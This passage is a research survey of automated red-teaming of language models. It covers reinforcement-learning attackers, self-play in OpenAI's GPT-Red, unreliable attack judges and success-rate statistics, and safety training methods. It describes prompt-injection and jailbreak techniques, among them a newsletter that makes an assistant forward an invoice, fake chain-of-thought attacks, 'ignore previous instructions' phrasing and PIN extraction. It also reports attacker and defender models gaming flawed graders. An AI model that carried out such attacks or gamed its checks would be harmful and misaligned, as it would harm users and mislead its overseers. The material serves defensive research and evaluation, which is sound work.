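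Wen and colleagues found that training an attacker against an easy target and a hard one at once worked much better than training it on the easy one first. The attacker that started with the easy target overfitted to it and still failed against the hard one. In the joint training, an attack earned full reward if it broke both models and partial reward if it broke only one. The attacker first learned to break the easy model, and occasionally one of those attacks also broke the hard model, which training could then reinforce.

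Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because they didn't need to preserve the attacker's other abilities and even a small penalty limited its success. Since Perez and colleagues, researchers had usually included the penalty to prevent gibberish and collapse. The attacks stayed readable without it, probably because the attacker started as a fluent language model and only attacks in a required format could earn a reward. When the team rewarded correct formatting separately, the attacker learned to format its outputs perfectly but didn't use them to attack.

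With these changes, an attacker with only 8 billion parameters succeeded on 98% of test scenarios against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. Before training, the same model had scored zero against both. But the method needs many queries. With 310 training goals, eight attacks per goal and 40 passes through the data, one run sends each target about 99,000 attacks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider who did this might well lose their account. A company attacking its own model doesn't have this problem. *PISmith* (2026), which presents a rival method, objects that the second target adds overhead without solving the underlying problem, and reports that RL-Hammer still does poorly on harder tests.

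Liu and colleagues made their easy target by fine-tuning copies of the hard one on harmful examples until the copies' safety training partly wore off. In Auto-RT, an attack scores 0 if it fails against the weakened copy, 1 if it breaks only the copy and 2 if it also breaks the original. The copy must be weak enough to fail fairly often but similar enough to the original that its failures are informative, and the researchers devised a measure to choose it. This approach requires access to the parameters of the target or a stand-in, which a developer has.

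Auto-RT also separates strategy from wording. One model proposes a general strategy, and a second, which does not learn, rewrites a particular harmful request to follow it. If the strategy repeats an earlier one, or the rewritten request has lost its original meaning, the program gives a penalty without querying the target model. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more resistant models in the tests, Auto-RT's best strategies averaged 13.5% success, compared with 0.5% for plain reinforcement learning. The targets were mostly small, older models, so it is unclear how well these results apply to current ones.

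### An attacker that takes new orders

An attacker model that can pursue only the goals it was trained on has to be retrained whenever a company has a new concern. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried to build one that accepts any goal described in plain language.

The researchers gave a large language model descriptions of failures from the garak scanner. For each goal, the model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the target's reply. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, received combinations of these examples and disguises. A judge model applied the rubric, and the attacker's reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for a badly formatted one.

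The best attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on new goals. Another version reached 38% on the new goals. The improvement on new goals is modest, but the test was fairly strict because it measured success with garak's own detectors, which the attacker had not trained against. Every attacker scored zero on some new goals because the generated instructions had drifted from what the detector checked for.

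Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained models. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewarding diversity, which sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it made training unstable and ruined some runs.

The main experiment showed little reward hacking. In earlier trials with a single goal and a garak detector as the reward, the attacks were simpler and the attacker exploited the detector more often. This fits Beutel and colleagues' results on prompt injection. Many goals with many different tests seem harder to game than a single goal with one test.

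### Self-play in GPT-Red

All these attackers trained against fixed targets. A weakness that an attacker could exploit at the start of training was still there at the end, so the attacker had little incentive to look for another. In self-play, the target is trained too. Once the target learns to resist an attack, that attack no longer earns reward, and the attacker has to find a new one. This discourages repetition without requiring a measure of variety.

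Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red this way. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for its Atlas browser agent, which could try out attacks in a simulator before choosing one. GPT-Red has a similar ability and faces many defenders. The earlier example of Maria's mailbox can serve to illustrate one round of its training:

1. The training program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender model. Here the conversation is Maria's request for a summary of her unread messages.
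2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a tool result, and a goal. Here the place is the body of the newsletter and the goal is to have an invoice forwarded to an outside address. The attacker receives this information and some context, such as Maria's message.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender through its query tool, revises them and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
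4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An attack that breaks the rules earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack into the newsletter, and the defender continues from the moment it opens the message.
6. The program scores both sides. The attacker succeeds if the invoice goes out. The defender succeeds if it ignores the instruction and Maria gets her summary.
7. The program updates the attacker and the defender according to their rewards.

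The attacker and defender can both fail, as when the defender neither forwards the invoice nor writes the summary. For direct prompt injections, the rewards are often symmetrical, because they may depend only on whether the defender followed its instructions. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or helping only in a safe way.

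The attacks became more elaborate during training. Early ones told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later, the attacker learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. A defender that finds such an imitation in a search result may treat it as its own reasoning and act on it. OpenAI calls this a fake chain-of-thought attack.

### What the attacker may touch

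A threat model defines what an attacker can see and change. GPT-Red is normally allowed to alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files. For example, it could rewrite one search result or add a market report to a folder that the defender is using to make slides. It is not allowed to alter privileged files, such as a user's file of standing instructions for a coding agent. Without these limits, the attacker could win by rewriting parts of the conversation that no outsider can reach, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that never happen.

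GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace or alter. It can query the defender a limited number of times, sometimes with the detailed feedback described in the previous section. Few real attackers would know that much, which makes training harder for the defender than real life. But training may also be easier in one way, because the usual threat model allows only one altered tool result, while a real attacker could plant matching lies on several websites.

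Wallace and colleagues built most of the environments from OpenAI's large stock of existing tasks for training its models to browse, write code, read email and call outside programs. They interrupt the defender partway through a task and let the attacker edit a marked section of what the defender is about to read. They still use the original task's test to check whether the defender did its job. OpenAI can also convert the tasks it adds to teach its models new skills, so the attack environments can keep up with what the models do.

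Some environments use images. The attacker might control a banner advertisement on a web page, which the defender sees in a screenshot, or it might replace a scanned document. The attacker has an image generator and must put the whole attack into the picture. A replacement image must still contain the facts the user asked for, so that the defender can finish its task. For direct prompt injections, the team built tasks with rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or answering only in a certain format.

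GPT-Red started from the parameters of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models, which Wallace and colleagues say makes it the largest publicly described safety training run. The team mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would still follow instructions, use coding tools and be honest. Wen and colleagues let their attacker specialise completely, but the broader training makes sense for a model that OpenAI wants to direct towards new targets.

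To see what the attacker training added, the team compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 without that training. Both models had the same tools and ten unfamiliar tasks that required getting a coding agent to leak data. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. In another set of unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. The tools alone therefore do not explain GPT-Red's results.

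### Is self-play worth the trouble?

Training two sides at once is more complicated than training one, and Wallace and colleagues ran several smaller experiments to test whether each part helps.

They first compared self-play to training against frozen attackers, whose parameters stay fixed while the defender learns. One frozen attacker wrote attacks from a prompt, and another could also refine them with the query tool. The defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, and the self-play attacker started as a helpful-only model. On held-out tests of direct prompt injection, the defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

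Self-play can also go in circles. An attacker might learn trick B to beat a defender that resists trick A, forget A, and then have to relearn it once the defender no longer resists it. To check for this, the researchers saved copies of both models during training and matched early and late versions against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which suggests that they were accumulating skills. The attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly during training, falling when the defender learned to resist the current approach.

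Training only the attacker made it better at beating the defender it trained against, but worse against others and more prone to mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues report this without figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

In preliminary self-play runs with one defender, the attacker still often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender kept changing. With many defenders that are robust in different ways, no single trick works on all of them, so the attacker does better by probing each one for its own weaknesses. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each model against the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which they take as a sign that the attacker had tailored its attacks.

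That is a better sign of variety than an embedding score, because putting a question about socks in front of an old attack would not produce it. Still, an attack might fail to transfer simply because it is fragile. Since these nine defenders were frozen, the variety came from their number and differences rather than from self-play. A large enough collection of fixed targets may provide much of the benefit, but no experiment in the paper compares such a collection with self-play at full scale.

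The paper omits much that another developer would need to know. It compares the computing power with that of OpenAI's other runs but gives no absolute figure or cost. It does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or give the number of environments or the limit on queries. It lists past models up to GPT-5.5 among the defenders in the final run, but does not specify how many defenders there were or how many kept learning. The self-play experiments used smaller or internal models and mostly direct prompt injections, while GPT-Red trained on a much wider range of attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's announcement, the company keeps GPT-Red internal so that its skills do not reach real attackers, but this also prevents outside researchers from testing it.

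## How is a successful attack recognised and counted?

Every attacker described so far depends on a judge to decide whether an attack worked. A judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a successful one (a false negative). These errors distort test results, and they can do more damage in training, where the judge's verdict is used as the reward.

### Programs that check a fact

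The simplest judge is a short program that checks, for example, whether a secret number appears in the reply. It costs little to run, it is consistent, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. It makes errors when its rule doesn't match what the developer meant. For example, a program that searches replies about the detective novel for the murderer's name would flag a reply that refuses to discuss whether Mrs Crane did it, but miss one that says the murderer is the woman who found the body.

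OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit this gap. In one task that Wallace and colleagues describe, the defender's instructions banned Unicode emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the defender failed when it complied, because the grading program treated the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. The rule was probably meant to exclude things like smiley faces. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use ambiguous cases like this. Rewarding these attacks teaches the attacker about the grader's flaws, and a defender penalised for them might learn to avoid Chinese.

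A false negative has the opposite effect, because the attacker gets no reward for a real attack and drops it. GPT-Red learned to work out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over repeated queries. A program that looked only for the complete PIN would miss most of those partial leaks.

A cruder program looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any reply without one as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by this measure, but 2.7% of the time when a language model scored the attack with a written rubric. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the target models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. An attacker trained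 with the phrase check as its reward could therefore score very well by confusing its target.

### Classifiers and models with a rubric

Checking whether a reply is harmful is harder than checking whether it contains a number. Some developers train a classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Others give a general language model a rubric and ask it to judge or score the reply.

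Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's older Llama models. The replies came from a gradient-based attack that used 520 harmful requests per model. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and counted 48 successes. The table compares four of the judges with those labels.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other replies counted as successes | Total counted |
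|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 58 |

Only 13 of the 58 successes that OpenAI Moderation counted match the human labels, although its total looks reasonable. It has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. It also scores the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. An attacker trained on its verdicts would get little reward for eliciting misinformation and could be rewarded for eliciting refusals that contain alarming words.

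OpenAI's GPT-4o, when given explicit criteria and asked for a yes or no, agreed with the human labels better than any other judge. When GPT-4o instead rated replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. If these ratings are used as a training reward, a low cutoff gives the attacker full reward for getting a partial answer, while a high cutoff gives it none for getting closer to a full one.

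A reply's style can also affect a model judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that restyling replies could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Adding adversarial text to the replies made some judges classify every harmful one as safe. A defender in training could therefore earn reward by changing the style of its answers while still giving the harmful content.

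### People

People can notice that a recipe is nonsense or that a "fake news" story is an obvious joke. When people at OpenAI inspected the one recorded success among a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, they found that it was a grading error. But people are too slow to score every attempt in a large training run, so they mostly write the criteria and check samples.

Human judges also make mistakes and disagree about what counts as a success. Wan and colleagues note that a judge with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Their criteria counted instructions for hacking as a success even if the steps would fail, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Other researchers use different criteria. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition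 of harm, and 23 gave none. If a developer tunes an automated judge to match one person's labels, the judge will tend to miss what that person misses, and training then rewards attacks that exploit those gaps.

Splitting the verdict into parts can reduce disagreement. Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, published such a scheme for cyberattacks in November 2026 in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Graders give one score for what the user asked for and another for how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. They score the request before reading the response, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless.

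The two scores together set the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). For example, if a model writes a working tool that scans for security holes, the finding is medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Graders score whole conversations, so three harmless-looking fragments that combine into a working attack count as a working attack.

Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Most people who ask AI models for security help are defenders, according to Oathout and colleagues, so a model that refuses them all protects few people. Scale's testers write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The scheme makes disagreements easier to locate, since two graders can see whether they differ over the request or the response. Experts still have to decide how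 dangerous a piece of code is.

### Attacks that should not count

A judge can correctly find that the target did something forbidden even though the attack was worthless. OpenAI dealt with this by using programs and language models to filter GPT-Red's attacks before rewarding them. These filters reject attacks that break GPT-Red's threat model. They may also require an attack to fit the expected format of a tool's output or stay under a certain length.

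OpenAI uses two more filters for jailbreaks. The first rejects attacks in which the attacker pastes forbidden instructions into its own message and asks for a translation. These could score high on the rubric, though a real user would learn little from text they already had. The second rejects attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation with a user.

The plausibility filter may deny reward to some strange-looking attacks that work in practice, since a criminal does not need to sound like an ordinary user. The filters that use language models are also judges, and an attacker could learn to exploit their errors. Wallace and colleagues call their checks highly effective, but they base this on reading examples and publish no error rates.

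### Judges under pressure

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing it with people on a fixed set of replies. Attacks produce different material, such as garbled or evasive text, and they produce a lot of it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how judges cope. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, kept replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 harmful. (The paper gives this share as 78%, but the numbers work out to 22%.)

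The researchers then tried four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Using a panel didn't make the verdicts reliable, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Refining the attacks also didn't consistently draw more harmful replies, which suggests that some of the refinement exploited quirks of the judge.

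This test was harder than ordinary use because the researchers kept only replies that one judge had already accepted, rightly or wrongly, which removed the obvious refusals that any judge classifies correctly. The four judges were also specialised models from 2024, and stronger models may do better. But training an attacker selects replies in a similar way, since the attacker keeps whatever the judge accepts.

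In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker, defender and judge in turn to keep the judge from falling behind. Several expert models vote on whether each reply is unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the judge learns from the result. The defender then earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful one. The judge's accuracy rose during training, but the test set kept only examples where two sets of automatic labels agreed, which probably left out many of the hardest cases.

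A simpler precaution is to score the final results with a judge that the attacker never trained against. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before deciding that the model has failed.

### Per attempt and per scenario

An attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds 30 times, all in three of the scenarios, its rate is 3% per attempt and 30% per scenario. Wallace and colleagues count scenarios when they compare sequential and independent attacks, but their figure of under 4% for GPT-Red's indirect injections against GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts.

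A low rate per attempt can still leave a model easy to break. If each attempt independently succeeds 0.5% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

$$1-0.995^{1000}\approx 99.3\%$$

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. After 1,000 attempts, there is again a 99.3% chance that the judge has reported at least one success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with an attack that makes random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false positives and the lowest afterwards.

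Repeating a request also exposes real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, Llama 2 never failed. With 100 replies per request, it failed on half of the requests according to the judge model with a rubric, about 42% according to an informal check by hand, and 100% according to the search for refusal phrases.

### Why real attempts are not independent

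The figure of 99.3% assumes that every attempt has the same 0.5% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. In practice, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average is still 0.5%, but attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 200 and never succeed in the other 199. Making a thousand attempts on each scenario would then produce a successful attack in only 0.5% of scenarios.

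Reality usually lies between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

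$$\mathrm{ASR}@N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the curve, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average chance per attempt is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ means many requests are nearly immune, so the success rate grows slowly with more attempts. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=19.9$, the average is again 0.5%, but 1,000 attempts per request succeed on only about 33% of requests.

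Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, making small random changes to the text succeeded less often than a rival attack on the first try, but more often by the fifteenth. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, the kind of relationship Feng and colleagues' formula predicts.

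Attempts on the same request can also affect one another, for example when an attacker learns from its failures. Repeating an identical prompt to a model that always gives the same answer provides no new information, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that success over many tries is meaningful only if the tries differ. Outside the laboratory, a company may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

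The usual measure counts a request as a success if any attempt works, which is appropriate when an attacker needs to get through only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) discusses a stricter measure that counts a request only if every attempt works. If an attack works half the time and each request gets ten independent attempts, the expected success rate is 99.9% under the usual measure and 0.1% under the stricter one.

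### Why rates from different studies rarely compare

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to create a common standard for automated red-teaming, having found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. Nobody had standardised the length of the target's replies, which could change a success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixed it at 512 tokens. The team used its set of 510 harmful behaviours to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models, and found no attack that worked well against every model and no model that resisted every attack. HarmBench also supplied judges, including a classifier that counts a clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the resulting code would not work.

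HarmBench made comparisons within the benchmark much fairer, but it could not settle what counts as harm. In Wan and colleagues' test, its classifier rated Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), though the difference could have been chance. OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% versus 3.5%), and the human labels showed little difference. Larger differences were more consistent across judges. Under all eight judges, an attack that tampers with the model's internal workings was far more effective than the gradient-based one, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

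A reported success rate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a gradient-based attack. The 89% came from the best of 392 replies per request, and the 31% from a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 fifty times and reached 83% success. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same requests, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, but the result suggests that many sophisticated attacks may add little beyond what repeating the original request achieves.

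The choice of test prompts can also make the count of successful attacks misleading. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Most developers wouldn't forbid a model from answering this, but the study would count an answer as a successful attack.

Even with identical goals and budgets, one judge can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

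$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Suppose attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time. On one model's replies the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so it reports 46%. On the other's it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so it reports 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both. Publishing a single accuracy figure would hide the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

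GPT-Red also gets more feedback from its target than most outsiders could. OpenAI ran some tests without the extra safeguards that surround its products, so Wallace and colleagues say those success rates are higher than a real attacker would achieve. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured success rate is therefore never a property of the model alone.

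Kaur also calculates how strong the evidence is when no attack succeeds. If harmful replies occur 1% of the time, 520 independent prompts would produce none only about 0.5% of the time, so zero successes is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If they occur 0.1% of the time, the same test would produce none about 59% of the time. When failures are rare, an attack that succeeds much more often against an unsafe model than a safe one can be more useful than thousands of extra prompts. An attack that succeeds equally often against both doesn't help tell them apart.

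## How are the failures trained away?

A confirmed attack gives the developer a prompt and a bad reply. To change the model's behaviour, the developer also needs either a better reply for the model to copy or a way to score the model's own replies. People can provide both, but slowly. Companies have instead had models write the better replies and score replies against written rules, and have used programs to check replies. Filters outside the model can also stop some attacks, but they don't change the model's behaviour.

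### Safe replies written by models

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early way to get safe replies without human writers. It started with a model trained only to be helpful, which therefore answered harmful requests. The researchers gave this model red-teaming prompts, then asked it to criticise its own answers using a written principle and rewrite them. If the first answer explained how to read a colleague's private email, the model might point out that this invades the colleague's privacy, then leave the method out of the rewrite. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers so that it learned to give them straight away.

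Meta's Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, or MART (2023), repeated the process over several rounds and trained the attacker as well as the target. One model wrote attacks and another answered them. The researchers used automatic scorers to pick out answers that were both safe and helpful, and fine-tuned the second model on those. They also fine-tuned the attacker on the attacks that had worked, then started another round. Meta reported that the rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 84.7% over four rounds.

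MART learns only from good answers and throws the bad ones away. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, used both. Their target answers each attack several times, and a classifier labels the answers. The program then pairs a safe answer $r_0$ with an unsafe answer $r_1$ to the same attack $p$ and trains the target to minimise

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_0\mid p)}{\pi_i(r_0\mid p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_1\mid p)}{\pi_i(r_1\mid p)}\right)\right]$$

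Here $\pi_i$ is the target from the previous round, $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the safe answer becomes more likely than it was under $\pi_i$, or the unsafe one less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. This method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The attacker trains the same way on pairs of successful and failed attacks.

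After two rounds, the target gave unsafe answers to 11% of the prompts in the team's own test set, compared with 33% for a target the team trained with a version of MART. The team also paired attackers with targets from different rounds, and the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
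| Original | 55% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| After round 1 | 88% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| After round 2 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 25% |
| After round 3 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 74% |

The final target resists the original attacker almost completely, but the final attacker still succeeds against it three times out of four. A developer who tested only with the original attacker would conclude that three rounds had nearly solved the problem.

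Fine-tuning on good replies may matter more than its simplicity suggests. Researchers at Google DeepMind were surprised to find that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. They caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a complete example of the right behaviour, and for an agent that works through a mailbox or a software project, that example can run to hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning needs only the attack and a way to score what the model does, which is one reason it has become common for training agents.

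### Scoring replies against written rules

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a language model replaced human raters in judging harmlessness. The researchers sampled two replies to a harmful prompt and asked the model which one better followed a principle from the constitution. They trained a preference model on many of these choices and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. People still compared replies for helpfulness.

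A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves a lot to the model's interpretation. For its rule-based rewards (2024), OpenAI broke the desired behaviour into small true-or-false statements, such as that the reply contains a brief apology, lectures the user, or includes the forbidden information. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a reply. The training program then combines a weighted sum of these estimates with an ordinary reward for helpfulness.

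The right combination depends on the request. A user who mentions self-harm should get a sympathetic reply, while one who asks for a weapon should get a short refusal. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the statements instead of paying people to compare thousands of replies again. OpenAI later used this kind of reward to train attackers too, in the work by Beutel and colleagues described earlier, where the rule concerned the attack's goal.

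In both methods, the rules affect only the score, so the model has to infer them from which replies earn reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) instead taught a reasoning model the text of the rules. The model first received prompts with the relevant safety policy and reasoned about the policy before replying. A judge model that also had the policy selected the best results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the selected reasoning and replies, so it learned to recall the policy unaided. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using a judge that scored its replies against the policy. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from this judge, and a later experiment illustrates why.

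These methods were still often used to teach a model when to refuse. That works badly for requests with both innocent and harmful uses. Someone who asks how to open a certain lock without a key may be a burglar or may have locked themselves out, and a model that has to choose between full help and refusal will fail one of them. With safe completions, which OpenAI introduced alongside GPT-5 in 2025, the reward depends on the reply and not on a guess about the user. In simplified form it is

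$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ is how safe it is, each between 0 and 1. Suppose full instructions for the lock score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains in general terms how such locks work and how to find a locksmith scores 0.7 and 1, and its reward of 0.7 beats both. The result still depends on a model's judgement of what is safe, and the previous section described how unreliable such judgements can be.

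### Rewards that a program can check

For some failures, a developer can avoid model judges altogether. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, built a set of training tasks at OpenAI that short Python programs can grade. The tasks teach the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages. The researchers define it by starting with all possible replies and going through the messages from the highest-ranking down. If $S$ is the set of replies still allowed and $T$ is the set that the next message asks for, the new allowed set is

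$$S_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}S\cap T & \text{if at least one reply is in both sets}\\ S & \text{if no reply is in both}\end{cases}$$

If the developer requires replies in the data format JSON and the user asks for French, the model should write JSON in French, which satisfies both. If the user asks for plain prose instead, the model should ignore that request because no reply can satisfy both.

Each task consists of a trusted instruction, a grading program, and an empty slot for a less trusted message. A language model wrote the instructions and programs, along with some sample replies that should pass and others that should fail. The researchers discarded any task whose program misgraded the samples and checked the rest by hand. The program checks only whether a reply follows the trusted instruction, so nothing the attacker writes in the slot can change what counts as a correct reply.

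The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. If a task involved counting, an attacker could win by making the model count thousands of words. The model would fail because counting is hard, and training on that failure would teach it nothing about whom to obey.

During training, a frozen attacker without safety training fills the slot. It tries a message on the current defender, receives a grade, revises the message, and submits its best version when it runs out of tries. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder over time because it adjusts them to a defender that keeps improving.

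Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Across 16 tests, the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1% before training. Against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

The training also improved behaviour that it never directly covered. The researchers had left out jailbreaks because a program can't grade them. When they put a safety policy in the system message, the trained model gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% before training. Learning to protect PINs and output formats apparently also made the model better at following a safety policy from a trusted source.

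Performance on conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve, staying at 86%. Scores on science and mathematics tests also held steady, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older model o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These losses are small, but a company that repeats this kind of training for each new model would have to check that they don't add up.

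### One update, worked through

Guo and colleagues sample several replies to each attack and use the grades to update the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains the calculation. Microsoft's method, AdvGRPO, trains both the attacker and the defender with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that trained RL-Hammer.

Take Maria's assistant again, and suppose it works through the same mailbox four times. Once it ignores the hidden instruction and writes the summary, which earns 1. Three times it forwards the invoice, which earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the four runs get these scores, called advantages:

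$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73,\qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx-0.58\ \text{(three times)}$$

The program then makes every token of the successful run more likely and every token of the other three less likely, but limits how far one batch can shift the probabilities. AdvGRPO also rescales the advantages across the batch, which changes their size but not which runs become more likely.

As with the attackers described earlier, a group in which every run earns the same reward teaches nothing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues set its advantages to zero. For a defender, this happens whether it failed four times or succeeded four times. If it resists an attack with probability $p$, independently in each run, the chance that four runs give a mixed result is

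$$1-p^4-(1-p)^4$$

The chance that four attempts at the same attack include both a success and a failure is 87.5% when the assistant resists half the time, 3.9% when it resists 99% of the time, and 0.4% when it resists 99.9% of the time. A fixed set of attacks therefore becomes less useful as training succeeds, and most of the computing power goes into runs that don't change the assistant. The practical reason to keep training against a strong attacker is that it supplies attacks the assistant resists only some of the time.

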